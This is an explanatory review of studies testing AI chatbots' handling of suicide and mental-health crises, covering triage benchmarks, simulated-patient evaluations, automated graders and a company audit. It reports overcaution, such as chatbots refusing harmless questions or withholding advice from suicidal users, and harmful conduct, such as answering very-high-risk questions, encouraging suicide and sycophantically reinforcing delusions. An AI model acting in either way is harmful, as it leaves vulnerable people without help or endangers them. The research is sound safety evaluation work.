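The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, they recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often noted that the person was getting much worse or could no longer stay safe, but argued that there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. A developer who tests only suicidal emergencies could miss this fault. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 cases, so their confidence ratings did not help identify the errors.

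Over-triage was far more common, accounting for 763 of the 786 errors. About half of the people who could have waited a day or two would have gone to emergency care at once. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, describes a more extreme result, with GPT-4o recommending hospital for every veteran in a set of cases, regardless of how acute the risk was.

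Much of the over-triage seems to come from where each chatbot sets its thresholds. The chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency, and those that missed the fewest emergencies tended to over-triage the most. When the researchers adjusted each chatbot's thresholds, accuracy improved and the chatbots missed no more emergencies than before. But the researchers tested the adjusted thresholds only on reworded versions of the same cases, so the improvement might not carry over to new cases.

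Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, and any two rating the same vignette chose the same level only 63% of the time. They agreed least about the two middle levels. But the chatbots under-triaged 8.1% of the cases that at least three-quarters of the clinicians called emergencies, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the missed emergencies.

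Newer models were not consistently better. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of four families. Gemini Pro's overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points, but the other three families changed by less than seven points, and two of them became less accurate. Detection of emergencies changed little in any family.

### Thirty questions, a hundred times each

The six very-high-risk questions that GPT-5.1 sometimes answered come from a widely used set of 30 by McBain and his colleagues. Thirteen clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each of the 30 directly. The very-low-risk questions are about statistics or policy, such as which state has the highest suicide rate, while the very-high-risk ones are about details that could make an attempt more lethal.

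According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, the team asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times in October 2024 and published the results in August 2025. The models directly answered none of the very-high-risk questions, but they handled questions at the intermediate risk levels less well. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions but only 73% of low-risk ones, and was reluctant to answer people looking for help. Gemini avoided most questions about suicide, whatever the risk. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the odds of a direct answer didn't differ significantly between very-low-risk questions and those rated low, medium or high.

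In January 2026, Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the maker of Ash, repeated the test on three newer OpenAI models and on Ash without its separate safety classifier. The table gives the share of direct answers.

| Risk of answering | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Low | 89% | 93% | 92% | 27% |
| Medium | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
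| High | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 followed the clinicians' ratings closely, answering less often at each higher level of risk. The newer GPT-5.1 did worse on this measure because it answered more high-risk questions than medium-risk ones.

Ash gave the fewest direct answers overall, 11% against 54 to 68% for the OpenAI models. Stamatis and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that Ash adjusts its directness to risk more appropriately. It directly answered only about one in twenty of the harmless questions about statistics and policy, a smaller share than at the low or medium risk level. Its low overall rate doesn't show that it adjusts to risk, because a chatbot that refused all 30 questions would score even lower.

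A chatbot could also score low by giving replies that are better than a refusal. If someone asks how many people die by suicide each year, a good reply might be to ask what prompted the question. That reply would count as indirect, as would a flat refusal or a bare phone number. A direct answer isn't necessarily harmful either, particularly when someone with suicidal thoughts asks for advice. To measure safety, graders would need to decide for each question whether a direct answer would help, and then examine what the chatbot said when it didn't give one.

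### The same model in an app and behind one

Companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other developers build the models into their own products. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model behaves the same way through the API as in its maker's own app. In March 2026, the RAND-led team, which included McBain, sent each of the 30 questions to five models 100 times through each route and collected 30,000 replies.

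Through the API, 77% of replies were direct, compared with 62% in the apps. The gap was widest for the riskier questions, with 80% against 48% for high-risk questions and 25% against 5% for very-high-risk ones. But these averages combine models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Very-high-risk questions, API | Very-high-risk questions, app | Suicidal user asks for advice, API | Suicidal user asks for advice, app |
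|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 1 of 600 | 35 of 600 | 100 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 289 of 600 | 0 of 600 | 98 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 of 600 | 86 of 600 | 97 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 258 of 600 | 16 of 600 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 of 600 | 1 of 600 | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

Claude's app had the best combination, as it never directly answered the most dangerous questions and always answered when a suicidal user asked for advice. Grok's app also avoided most of the dangerous questions, but it never directly answered the suicidal user. Both changes lowered Grok's overall share of direct answers, so that figure does not distinguish caution from failure to advise. Contrary to the general pattern, ChatGPT answered more of the dangerous questions in its app than through the API.

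Cantor and colleagues call directness a "coarse safety proxy" because it doesn't measure how harmful an answer is. They also counted crisis referrals, which appeared in about two-thirds of the direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions. A referral may make a dangerous answer less harmful, but the user still receives the information.

The researchers couldn't tell which part of each app caused the difference. An app may add filters, pre-written crisis replies or a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message). Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts for their apps, but OpenAI and Meta don't.

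Anthropic's own reports show how much a system prompt can matter. In June 2026 Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had got worse in some respects at responding to people who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt in its app, and said it was working on a training fix for later models. Companies that build on these models through the API don't get that prompt. In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that the app's safety instructions again improved the results.

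A developer who builds a mental health chatbot on someone else's model therefore can't rely on the safety record of that model's app. The API results in the table are close to a worst case, because the researchers gave the models no system prompt. A developer's own instructions would probably help, but only a test of the finished product can show how much. The crisis-handling study, the triage study and the replication with Ash all accessed the models through an API, so their results may not match what people see in the apps.

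### When nearly every reply passes

Some older tests are saturated, meaning they no longer show differences between models. SimpleSafetyTests, which Bertie Vidgen and colleagues published in 2023, consists of clearly dangerous requests that any safe model should refuse. Stamatis and colleagues ran its 20 prompts on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders 100 times each. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each gave safe replies all 2,000 times, and Ash did so 1,999 times.

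The most likely reason is that developers have trained models to refuse obvious requests. The prompts are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them. A saturated test is still useful as a first check, because a model that fails it has a serious fault. But it can't show which of two passing models is safer, or whether either one refuses too much.

The 2,000 replies came from only 20 prompts, so they may provide no more information than 20 independent trials. In that case, even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate for similar requests.

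The same models did much worse on 30 prompts written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, with ten each on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and substance use. An automated grader judged 12% of GPT-5's replies about self-harm and suicide harmful, along with 44% of GPT-5.1's, 29% of GPT-5.2's and 0.4% of Ash's. These percentages may be based on fewer separate replies than the 1,000 stated for each model. Every count of harmful replies for the OpenAI models, across all three topics, is a multiple of ten, which would be very unlikely if all the replies were separate. Even so, the contrast with the perfect scores on SimpleSafetyTests is too large to dismiss.

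Companies have responded to easy tests by writing harder ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares an August 2025 version of GPT-5 with an October version on a newer set of tests. The score for replies to people who express an intent to harm themselves rose from 0.874 to 0.933, and the score for other mental health conversations rose from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The size of the second increase suggests that a new test can become much less useful for comparing models within months, once a developer works on the behaviour it measures.

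A chatbot can less easily pass a test by refusing everything if the test reports one score for harmful requests and another for harmless ones. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless replies to harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models. If the replication with Ash also scored replies to harmless questions, Ash would lose points for its reluctance to answer them.

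### What one message leaves out

People often reveal suicidal thoughts gradually, but the messages in the triage study included every fact a clinician would need. Their median length was 564 words, and few people in distress would supply so much information at the start. The crisis-handling study used some real conversations but joined the user's messages into one and dropped the replies. A model therefore received the first hint and the later disclosure together, so the test couldn't show whether the model would have detected the hint alone.

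These tests also can't measure follow-up, because they end before the person can answer a question. The triage study required an immediate recommendation, so a chatbot couldn't ask a question and revise its assessment. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that chatbots seldom offered to check later whether their advice had helped. Even when one did, the test couldn't show whether it would follow through.

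One more message can change the result, and the first replies alone don't show how. Stamatis and colleagues followed each of the campaign group's prompts with a short, innocent-sounding reason for asking. On self-harm and suicide, Ash's share of harmful replies rose from 0.4% to 10% and GPT-5.1's from 44% to 54%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 29% to 23%.

Finally, a test with a single message can't show how the person or the chatbot's safeguards change over time. Cantor and colleagues point out that companies often update their apps unannounced, so even the study's March 2026 results may no longer describe the apps people use.

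## What do tests with whole conversations show?

Researchers usually test whole conversations by having a simulated patient talk to the chatbot and an automated grader score its replies. In these tests, the best general-purpose chatbots do much better than companion apps. They recognise most crises and seldom encourage suicide. Their more common failures are asking too few questions and giving incomplete directions for getting help.

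### How a simulated conversation becomes a score

VERA-MH, the test of suicide risk that Belli and colleagues built, follows the usual steps:

1. Clinicians approve a set of personas, which are descriptions of invented users. VERA-MH has 100: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and ten at no risk. They also differ in age, money worries, isolation, past suicidal thoughts and willingness to talk about them.
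2. A language model, the simulated patient, takes on one persona and talks to the chatbot under test for up to 30 turns. Each persona has two separate conversations, and the chatbot remembers nothing from one to the next.
3. An automated grader reads the conversation and applies a rubric. It answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, about five areas: detecting possible risk, confirming it, guiding the person to human care, keeping the conversation supportive, and respecting the limits of AI.
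4. In each area, the questions start with the most serious faults. The first fault that the grader finds settles the rating, which is either "High Potential for Harm" or "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". If it finds no fault, the rating is "Best Practice".
5. A program calculates the share of conversations that received each rating.

In early versions, the grader received the whole rubric at once, and the developers couldn't tell why it had chosen a rating. Now the grader answers separate questions, so they can see which fault led to the rating. Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that testing one company's model cost about $220, so a company could afford to repeat the test for every update.

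### Noticing danger and asking about it

VERA-MH's scores mean little unless clinicians would give similar ones. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* checked this on 90 conversations between simulated patients and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The conversations came from an earlier version of VERA-MH, which had ten personas at four levels of risk (none, low, high and immediate). Three clinicians from a group of six at Spring Health rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot was in it. Spring Health paid for the study, and all the researchers work for the company and own shares in it.

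Agreement among the clinicians, corrected for chance, was 0.77, and the grader's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. Neither the clinicians nor the grader rated the chatbots highly. About 24% of the clinicians' ratings were "High Potential for Harm", and only 31% were "Best Practice". The most common serious fault the grader found was failing to ask about suicidal thoughts or safety when there were signs of risk, which happened in half of the conversations.

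Those chatbots are now old, but *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in some newer ones. Most of the researchers work at British universities, but two worked for the company Kivira Health, and one of those two has since moved to OpenAI. The study's simulated patients act out 200 vignettes, developed partly from the accounts of people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. Forty vignettes contain no risk. The others contain one or more of these problems, which the patient can reveal gradually over as many as 20 turns. The team tested 33 models in 125 configurations, with many of the models given several sets of instructions and reasoning settings.

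Scores for clinical judgement, which covers recognising and interpreting risk, averaged 99.8 out of 100. Scores for risk exploration averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Nearly all the chatbots noticed the danger, but some hardly asked what was causing it, how urgent it was or what might keep the person safe. Without those answers, a chatbot has little basis for choosing between a safety plan and emergency services.

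GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest on judgement and exploration combined. The team adds new models to a public leaderboard, so these rankings may change.

Even clinicians found urgency hard to judge. Two clinicians rating the same conversation for suicide risk (none, low, high or imminent) chose the same level 65.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for self-harm. Across the four kinds of risk, most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, particularly high and imminent.

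In tests by Vowels and colleagues, neither supportive instructions nor more time to reason reliably improved chatbots' combined risk scores, and the average effect of either change was close to zero. The instructions told models to act as a warm source of emotional support and to clarify ambiguous concerns gently. They raised the score of one small model, IBM's Granite 4.0 H Micro, by 17.9 points, but lowered scores in 37 of 61 comparisons. More reasoning lowered scores in 21 of 30 comparisons.

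### Incomplete directions to help

A chatbot that recognises a crisis may still give the person poor directions for getting help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the AI company Scale AI, tested 25 models for this problem. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations in advance, so the user's messages stay the same whatever the chatbot replies. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others.

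Each conversation has its own rubric of about ten criteria, which clinicians weighted by importance. Three automated graders vote on whether the chatbot's last reply meets each one, and

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

The median model scored 71.4%, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. Ideal answers written by clinicians scored 98.7%, so the criteria are achievable, but this isn't a fair human baseline because the clinicians could see the rubric as they wrote.

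In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about resources, such as naming a particular crisis service. In a sample of 200 of these incomplete cases, 94.5% still offered some route to human help, 77% named a crisis line or emergency service, and 5.5% offered no route. If the sample is typical, the models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the crises they recognised (0.353 × 0.055).

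The scoring rule accounts for some of the other omissions. In 21% of the incomplete cases with several messages, the chatbot had mentioned a way to get help earlier but left it out of the last reply. Users could scroll up to find it, but they might not do so in acute distress.

The models had more trouble with de-escalation, where the median score was 46.0% and the best was 74.6%. They did no better when the user's situation was more urgent. One model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user grew more agitated but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide, so its filter seems to have been triggered by something other than suicide risk. A test for harmful text alone would have counted every empty response as a pass.

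Models sometimes omit things they can recognize in another reply. Rein and colleagues gave 22 of the models pairs of replies, in which one met a criterion and the other missed it, and asked which was better. Then they disclosed the criterion and asked which reply met it. For 85% of the lost marks, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but hadn't preferred it. When the missing item was a resource, 39% of the models' explanations justified leaving it out. Developers and clinicians may therefore need to decide how readily a chatbot should refer people before more training can correct these omissions.

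A reply can also do harm even when it includes a good referral. The San Francisco nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). The simulations covered 77 model versions, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026). Recent models were much less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide even when the user's distress should have been obvious, and they often urged the user to seek support in the same reply. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to produce such material without expressing concern.

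### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Some replies do harm only through repetition. Suppose a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks a chatbot whether he has contaminated his kitchen. The chatbot reassures him, and he feels better for a few minutes. He learns to ask again for the relief, and each reassurance helps keep the compulsion going. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes similar loops in other conditions. In psychosis, for example, a chatbot that agrees that the neighbours are watching the user may draw out more elaborate suspicions and then agree with those too.

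The researchers built SIM-VAIL to look for these loops. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. They ran each of the 30 resulting profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. An automated grader scored every exchange on 13 kinds of risk.

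Concerning behaviour tended to increase as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for such behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok. The kinds of risk also traded off against one another, so reducing one may increase another.

The rise may be smaller with ordinary users. SIM-VAIL's simulated users tried to draw out harmful replies, and a conversation could end as soon as they succeeded, so the test's design often put the worst reply last. Microsoft employs one of the researchers, and its Copilot assistant was not among the nine chatbots. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the work as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026).

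Other tests also suggest that gradual or subtle risk is harder to handle. The Seattle company mpathic tested six models in 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the signs were subtle or emerged over a long conversation. In a test by Rein and colleagues, trained testers tried to provoke Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for about 40 exchanges per conversation and got at least one violation in 18 of 20 conversations. In 15 of them, the chatbot was too eager to agree with the user. These testers were looking for failures in a single model, so the 90% rate is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would encounter a violation.

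In DistressBench, models scored 68.5% on conversations with several messages and 74.2% on those with one, but it is unclear whether length itself caused the difference. The longer conversations may have been harder or had stricter rubrics. Clinicians also marked which turns had gone wrong, but they agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.03), and the researchers dropped that analysis.

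A fixed script can separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its difficulty. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), a young person sends the same 25 messages about everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend, whatever the chatbot says. In one version, five signs of risk appear one at a time, in every fifth message. In another, all five appear together in message 21. The signs are nearly the same in both versions, so a difference in the chatbot's response would mostly reflect how the signs were spread out.

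### Companion apps

Most of these tests send messages to a model through an API, which leaves out the characters and instructions that a companion app adds. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested companion apps through their public interfaces instead. Five of the six researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and one works for the research group FAR.AI.

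One test used six personas, from teenagers to an elderly widow, each at two stages: suicidal thoughts without a plan, and explicit planning. The simulated patients had 960 conversations of 20 turns with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general-purpose chatbots. An automated grader flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as glorifying suicide, shaming the user or taking the place of professional care, and could give one reply several flags.

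| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The character called "Therapist" did worst, so its name would have given users false confidence. Companion apps' replies were often attentive and nonjudgmental, but they included crisis referrals less often than those of general-purpose chatbots (5.4% vs. 82.9%).

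The gap widened when the simulated patient moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan. Replika's average rose from 6 flags per conversation to 18. In 170 of the 240 planning conversations with companion apps, the app glorified suicide or made it seem normal, encouraged a step towards it, or gave harmful information. The share of conversations with five or more flags fell from 23.3% to 10% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok, even though Grok usually detected that the patient was in danger.

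Six experts reviewed the rubric's definitions, but the researchers don't report checking the grader's marks against human ratings of the conversations. The grader, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as GPT-5.5. The difference between 10% and more than 80% is probably too large for grading errors to explain, but the exact counts are less certain. The three Character.AI characters also can't represent the tens of millions on the site, particularly since the researchers chose one because it was a bully.

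### How one model can score 99 and still fail

GPT-5.5 scored about 99 out of 100 overall on K-Bench, but received at least one harmful flag in 48.3% of its conversations in Liao and colleagues' test. Both findings can be right because the tests have different users, rules and ways of combining results.

| Test | The user | What counts against the chatbot | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Reveals risk more or less openly and may leave | The worst fault in each area | Share of conversations with each rating |
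| K-Bench | Reveals risk gradually | Each item it handles badly or only partly well | Average score out of 100 |
| SIM-VAIL | Tries to draw out harmful replies | Risk in each exchange and in the whole conversation | Average risk, from 1 to 10 |
| DistressBench | Sends messages written in advance | Each criterion missing from the last reply | Weighted share of criteria met |
| Companion-app test | Has suicidal thoughts or a plan | Any harmful behaviour in any reply | Share of conversations with flags |

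GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 flags over 20 replies in the companion-app test. Even if every flag was on a different reply, about 90% of its replies had none, so GPT-5.5 looks much worse when results are counted by conversation than by reply.

A requirement to meet every criterion has a similar effect. If a chatbot meets each of ten criteria 71.4% of the time, and the criteria are independent, it will meet all ten in only

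0.714¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

or 3% of conversations. The median model in DistressBench met every criterion in 2.3%. Its score of 71.4% makes it look mediocre, while 2.3% makes it look hopeless.

An average can also hide a serious weakness in one area. K-Bench's overall score covers seven areas, and most chatbots do well in six of them. If all seven counted equally, a chatbot with 100 in six areas and 22 in risk exploration would average 89. K-Bench also leaves items out of the score if the conversation never reached them. This is fair to a chatbot that spent its 20 turns exploring several risks carefully, but it can also prevent a chatbot from losing points when it was merely slow to reach safety planning.

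Results can also depend on which product is tested. K-Bench tested GPT-5.5 through an API with the researchers' own instructions, while Liao and colleagues used the public chatbot. Cantor and colleagues showed, using single messages, that the same model can behave quite differently through an API than in the public chatbot.

For an intolerable failure, such as encouraging suicide, the useful measure is the share of conversations in which it happens at least once. An average score works for skills that a chatbot can perform more or less well, as long as the developer reports risk exploration separately.

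### Do simulated patients behave like real ones?

VERA-MH's first simulated patients wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues told them to write more like their personas and to leave if the chatbot was no longer useful. Many then ended the conversation in apparent frustration, as a real user might.

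The clinicians in the validation study gave the simulated patients a median score of 4 out of 5 for realistic presentation and 3 for realistic communication. Their most common complaint was that the patients repeated themselves. The developers have since given the patients a memory of what they have already said, which seems to help.

A more serious problem was that the patients often didn't follow their personas. The clinicians' rating of suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and most of the mismatched ratings were lower than intended. Their rating of how openly the patient disclosed risk matched only 36.5% of the time. A good result with a "low disclosure" persona therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot can recognise a hint.

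Vowels and colleagues compared the wording of their simulated patients with 50 real voice conversations between users and a chatbot called Amanda. The wording overlapped substantially, and the researchers conclude that the simulated patients are realistic. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covered only patients with no risk. It also used fragments of about 20 words, which can't show whether a simulated suicidal person changes the subject, denies everything or gives up when a real one would.

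Clinicians may not be ideal judges of realism either. Belli and colleagues point out that therapists know how people talk in therapy, but people usually write to chatbots much more directly. To get closer to actual use, Transluce adjusted its simulated users using anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found by scanning their users' chats. The companies did not share the conversations themselves. This approach is promising, but the companies under test controlled the information.

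Real people can also play the patients, as mental health professionals did for Judd and colleagues. They can react to a cold reply in ways that a script can't, but they are too slow and expensive for tens of thousands of conversations, and professionals playing patients are only imagining the crisis.

### What a grader learns from clinicians

An automated grader that matches clinicians will also miss whatever they miss, and it may treat one answer as correct where clinicians really disagree. In the VERA-MH study, pairs of clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time. Their most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst, partly because one answer on the form could change the whole rating. All six clinicians had the same employer and training, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

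Depending on the model used, the grader gave a rating of highly harmful in 77 to 85% of the cases where most clinicians did. GPT-4o still gave this rating about as often overall as the clinicians (22% against 24%), because it also gave it to some replies that they considered acceptable. Such a grader can compare chatbots reasonably well, but a developer who wants to show that a dangerous failure never occurred needs people to read conversations that the grader passed.

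K-Bench's grader matched the clinicians' agreed answers on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. This doesn't make the grader a better judge than a clinician, because the agreed answers combine several people's ratings, which removes individual slips. The percentages also aren't corrected for chance agreement. The grader matched every agreed answer about clinical judgement, but if nearly all chatbots deserve full marks for that, a grader that always gave full marks would do almost as well. It matched 77.5% of the agreed answers about the severity of suicide risk, which vary more.

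Grading a reply is also a different skill from writing one. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the three models that grade replies in DistressBench, ranked last among the 25 chatbots, mostly because it failed to recognise crises. The grading panel nevertheless agreed with individual clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.73 against 0.64), and a panel of three other models produced almost the same ranking.

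Scores on a detailed rubric may still reflect length rather than quality. Muse Spark 1.2's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 for the models as a group, and longer replies had more chances to satisfy a criterion. When the researchers adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. They note that this adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes up space, but someone in crisis may not be able to read 747 words. The researchers also found only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall opinion of a reply.

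### Public tests, secret tests and the people who run them

Once a test is public, developers can train their models to pass it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* connects this with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people start aiming for it. VERA-MH generates new conversations for every run, so a model can't memorise them. But its personas and rubric are public, so a developer could still tune a chatbot to both.

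Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's patient instructions, scoring examples and transcripts secret. This makes it harder to train a model for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scoring is fair. The secrecy is also incomplete because every test sends the simulated patients' messages to the company that runs the model. Rein and colleagues instead release half of DistressBench and keep the other half private, so they can check whether a model does suspiciously well on the public half.

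Publishing test data matters most when the testers have a stake in the result. Spring Health provides mental health care, so it could compete with the chatbots it evaluates or one day sell its own. Its researchers have published the simulated conversations and the clinicians' ratings, so sceptics can grade the conversations again. If a test is kept secret, an outside auditor needs to check the ratings instead.

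A company that runs a public test on its own chatbot can also repeat the test and report only the best result. Belli and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say an independent party would have to verify the code version and settings. The same party could run the test on the finished product, with new personas and a pass mark the company had published beforehand.

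## What is known about failures in real use?

The best evidence about real use comes from a company's audit of its own chatbot. The audit found very few failures, but the psychologists who checked it did not read the conversations that neither automated detector had flagged. OpenAI has published figures about ChatGPT, but they don't include how often people at risk get a bad reply. Families have made some individual failures public after a death.

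### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

Stamatis and colleagues audited conversations with Ash, a chatbot whose safety classifier shows a crisis banner independently of what the chatbot writes. Most of the team works for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. They randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to let researchers use their data.

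1. An automated grader assessed every conversation four times for signs of suicidal ideation or non-suicidal self-injury. In the September batch, one positive result out of four was enough to flag a conversation. In the December batch, it took three.
2. The researchers compared the grader's flags with those of Ash's classifier. If both had flagged a conversation, they counted it as handled, because the classifier triggers the banner.
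3. Two clinical psychologists read the conversations that only the grader had flagged. They decided whether each one contained risk and, if so, whether Ash had given crisis resources in its replies. A third psychologist settled the few disagreements.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Grader flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
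| Classifier flagged too | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Classifier did not flag, so psychologists read | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists found risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Ash gave crisis resources itself | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| User got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved self-injury, not suicide. In one, the only sign was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact a person but didn't name a service. In the third, Ash helped someone through an urge to self-harm without mentioning a crisis line, and the user later left a comment saying the urge had passed.

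The researchers describe these as edge cases, which seems fair, but the third also shows a weakness in the measure. The audit counted a conversation that apparently helped as a failure because it lacked a phone number, and it would have counted a cold or confusing reply with one as a success.

### What the audit supports

Stamatis and colleagues report no missed suicide risk in 20,000 conversations and a miss rate of 0.015% for self-injury. Most of those conversations contained no known risk that could have been missed. The psychologists confirmed risk in 80. Both programs flagged another 456, but nobody checked these and some may have been false alarms, so at most 536 conversations were known to contain risk.

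Of these, the classifier caught at most

456 / 536 ≈ 85%

If a fifth of the 456 were false alarms, the figure would be 82%. Ash itself gave crisis resources in 77 (96%) of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed. This is the audit's most useful finding because it measures how often Ash catches what the classifier misses. A product that relied on the classifier alone would have left all 80 users without crisis resources.

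No known suicide case went without crisis resources. By the rule of three, zero failures in 536 trials gives an upper bound of 3/536, or about 0.6%. Dividing by all 20,000 conversations would give 0.015%, 37 times lower, and make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Even 0.6% is too low, because the 536 include conversations about self-injury. If only half concerned suicide, the bound would be 1.1%. For suicide and self-injury together, three failures in 536 give an upper bound of about 1.4%.

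These bounds apply only to the kind of conversation that the grader flagged, and the grader may have been more likely to miss conversations in which Ash failed. Its instructions describe a transcript of a user chatting with Ash, so it presumably saw Ash's replies. When Ash recognised a hint and mentioned a crisis line, the reply gave the grader an obvious clue that was absent when Ash missed the hint. Ash's 96% may therefore be too high.

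The drop from three failures in September to none in December doesn't show that Ash improved, either. The December rule was stricter, so the psychologists read only a quarter as many conversations. About half of those contained risk, compared with one in six in September. The psychologists didn't read the December conversations that the grader flagged only once or twice, and some of those may have contained failures.

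The paper also contrasts Ash's low failure rate in real use with its higher rates on published tests, but the two aren't comparable because the tests counted harmful or direct answers to dangerous questions, while the audit counted missing crisis resources. The audit didn't look for harmful advice or measure false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that false alarms need study, and that results could differ among people who have acute psychosis or have just left a psychiatric hospital.

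### Estimating the cases that nobody saw

The researchers call their 0.38% failure rate (three of the 800 flagged conversations) a lower bound, because if both programs missed a conversation that showed risk, no psychologist would have seen it.

The most direct solution is to have clinicians read a random sample of conversations that the grader did not flag. There were 19,200 of these. Suppose clinicians read 1,000 and found no risk. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the 19,200 could still contain risk, which is about 58 conversations. If all 58 users had received no crisis resources, the failure rate would be

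(3 + 58) / (536 + 58) ≈ 10%

If clinicians read 3,000 conversations and found no hidden cases, the possible number of hidden cases would fall to about 19, and the worst-case failure rate to about 4%. At ten minutes per conversation, this would take 500 hours, which a company with a commercial product can afford. Clinicians could save time by reading a larger share of the conversations that the grader had flagged once or twice, as long as the final calculation accounted for the uneven sampling.

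Two detectors can also provide an estimate, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first catch probably included about half of the fish in the lake. For risk-bearing conversations, the formula is

missed by both ≈ (caught only by the grader × caught only by the classifier) / caught by both

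Suppose psychologists had also read everything that only the classifier flagged, and had confirmed 40 cases. If all 456 shared flags were correct, the estimate would be 80 × 40 / 456, or about seven cases that both the classifier and the grader missed. The classifier caught 85% of the cases the grader found, so it probably also caught about 85% of those the grader missed. If 40 is 85% of that second group, the group contains about 47 cases, and the classifier missed seven of them.

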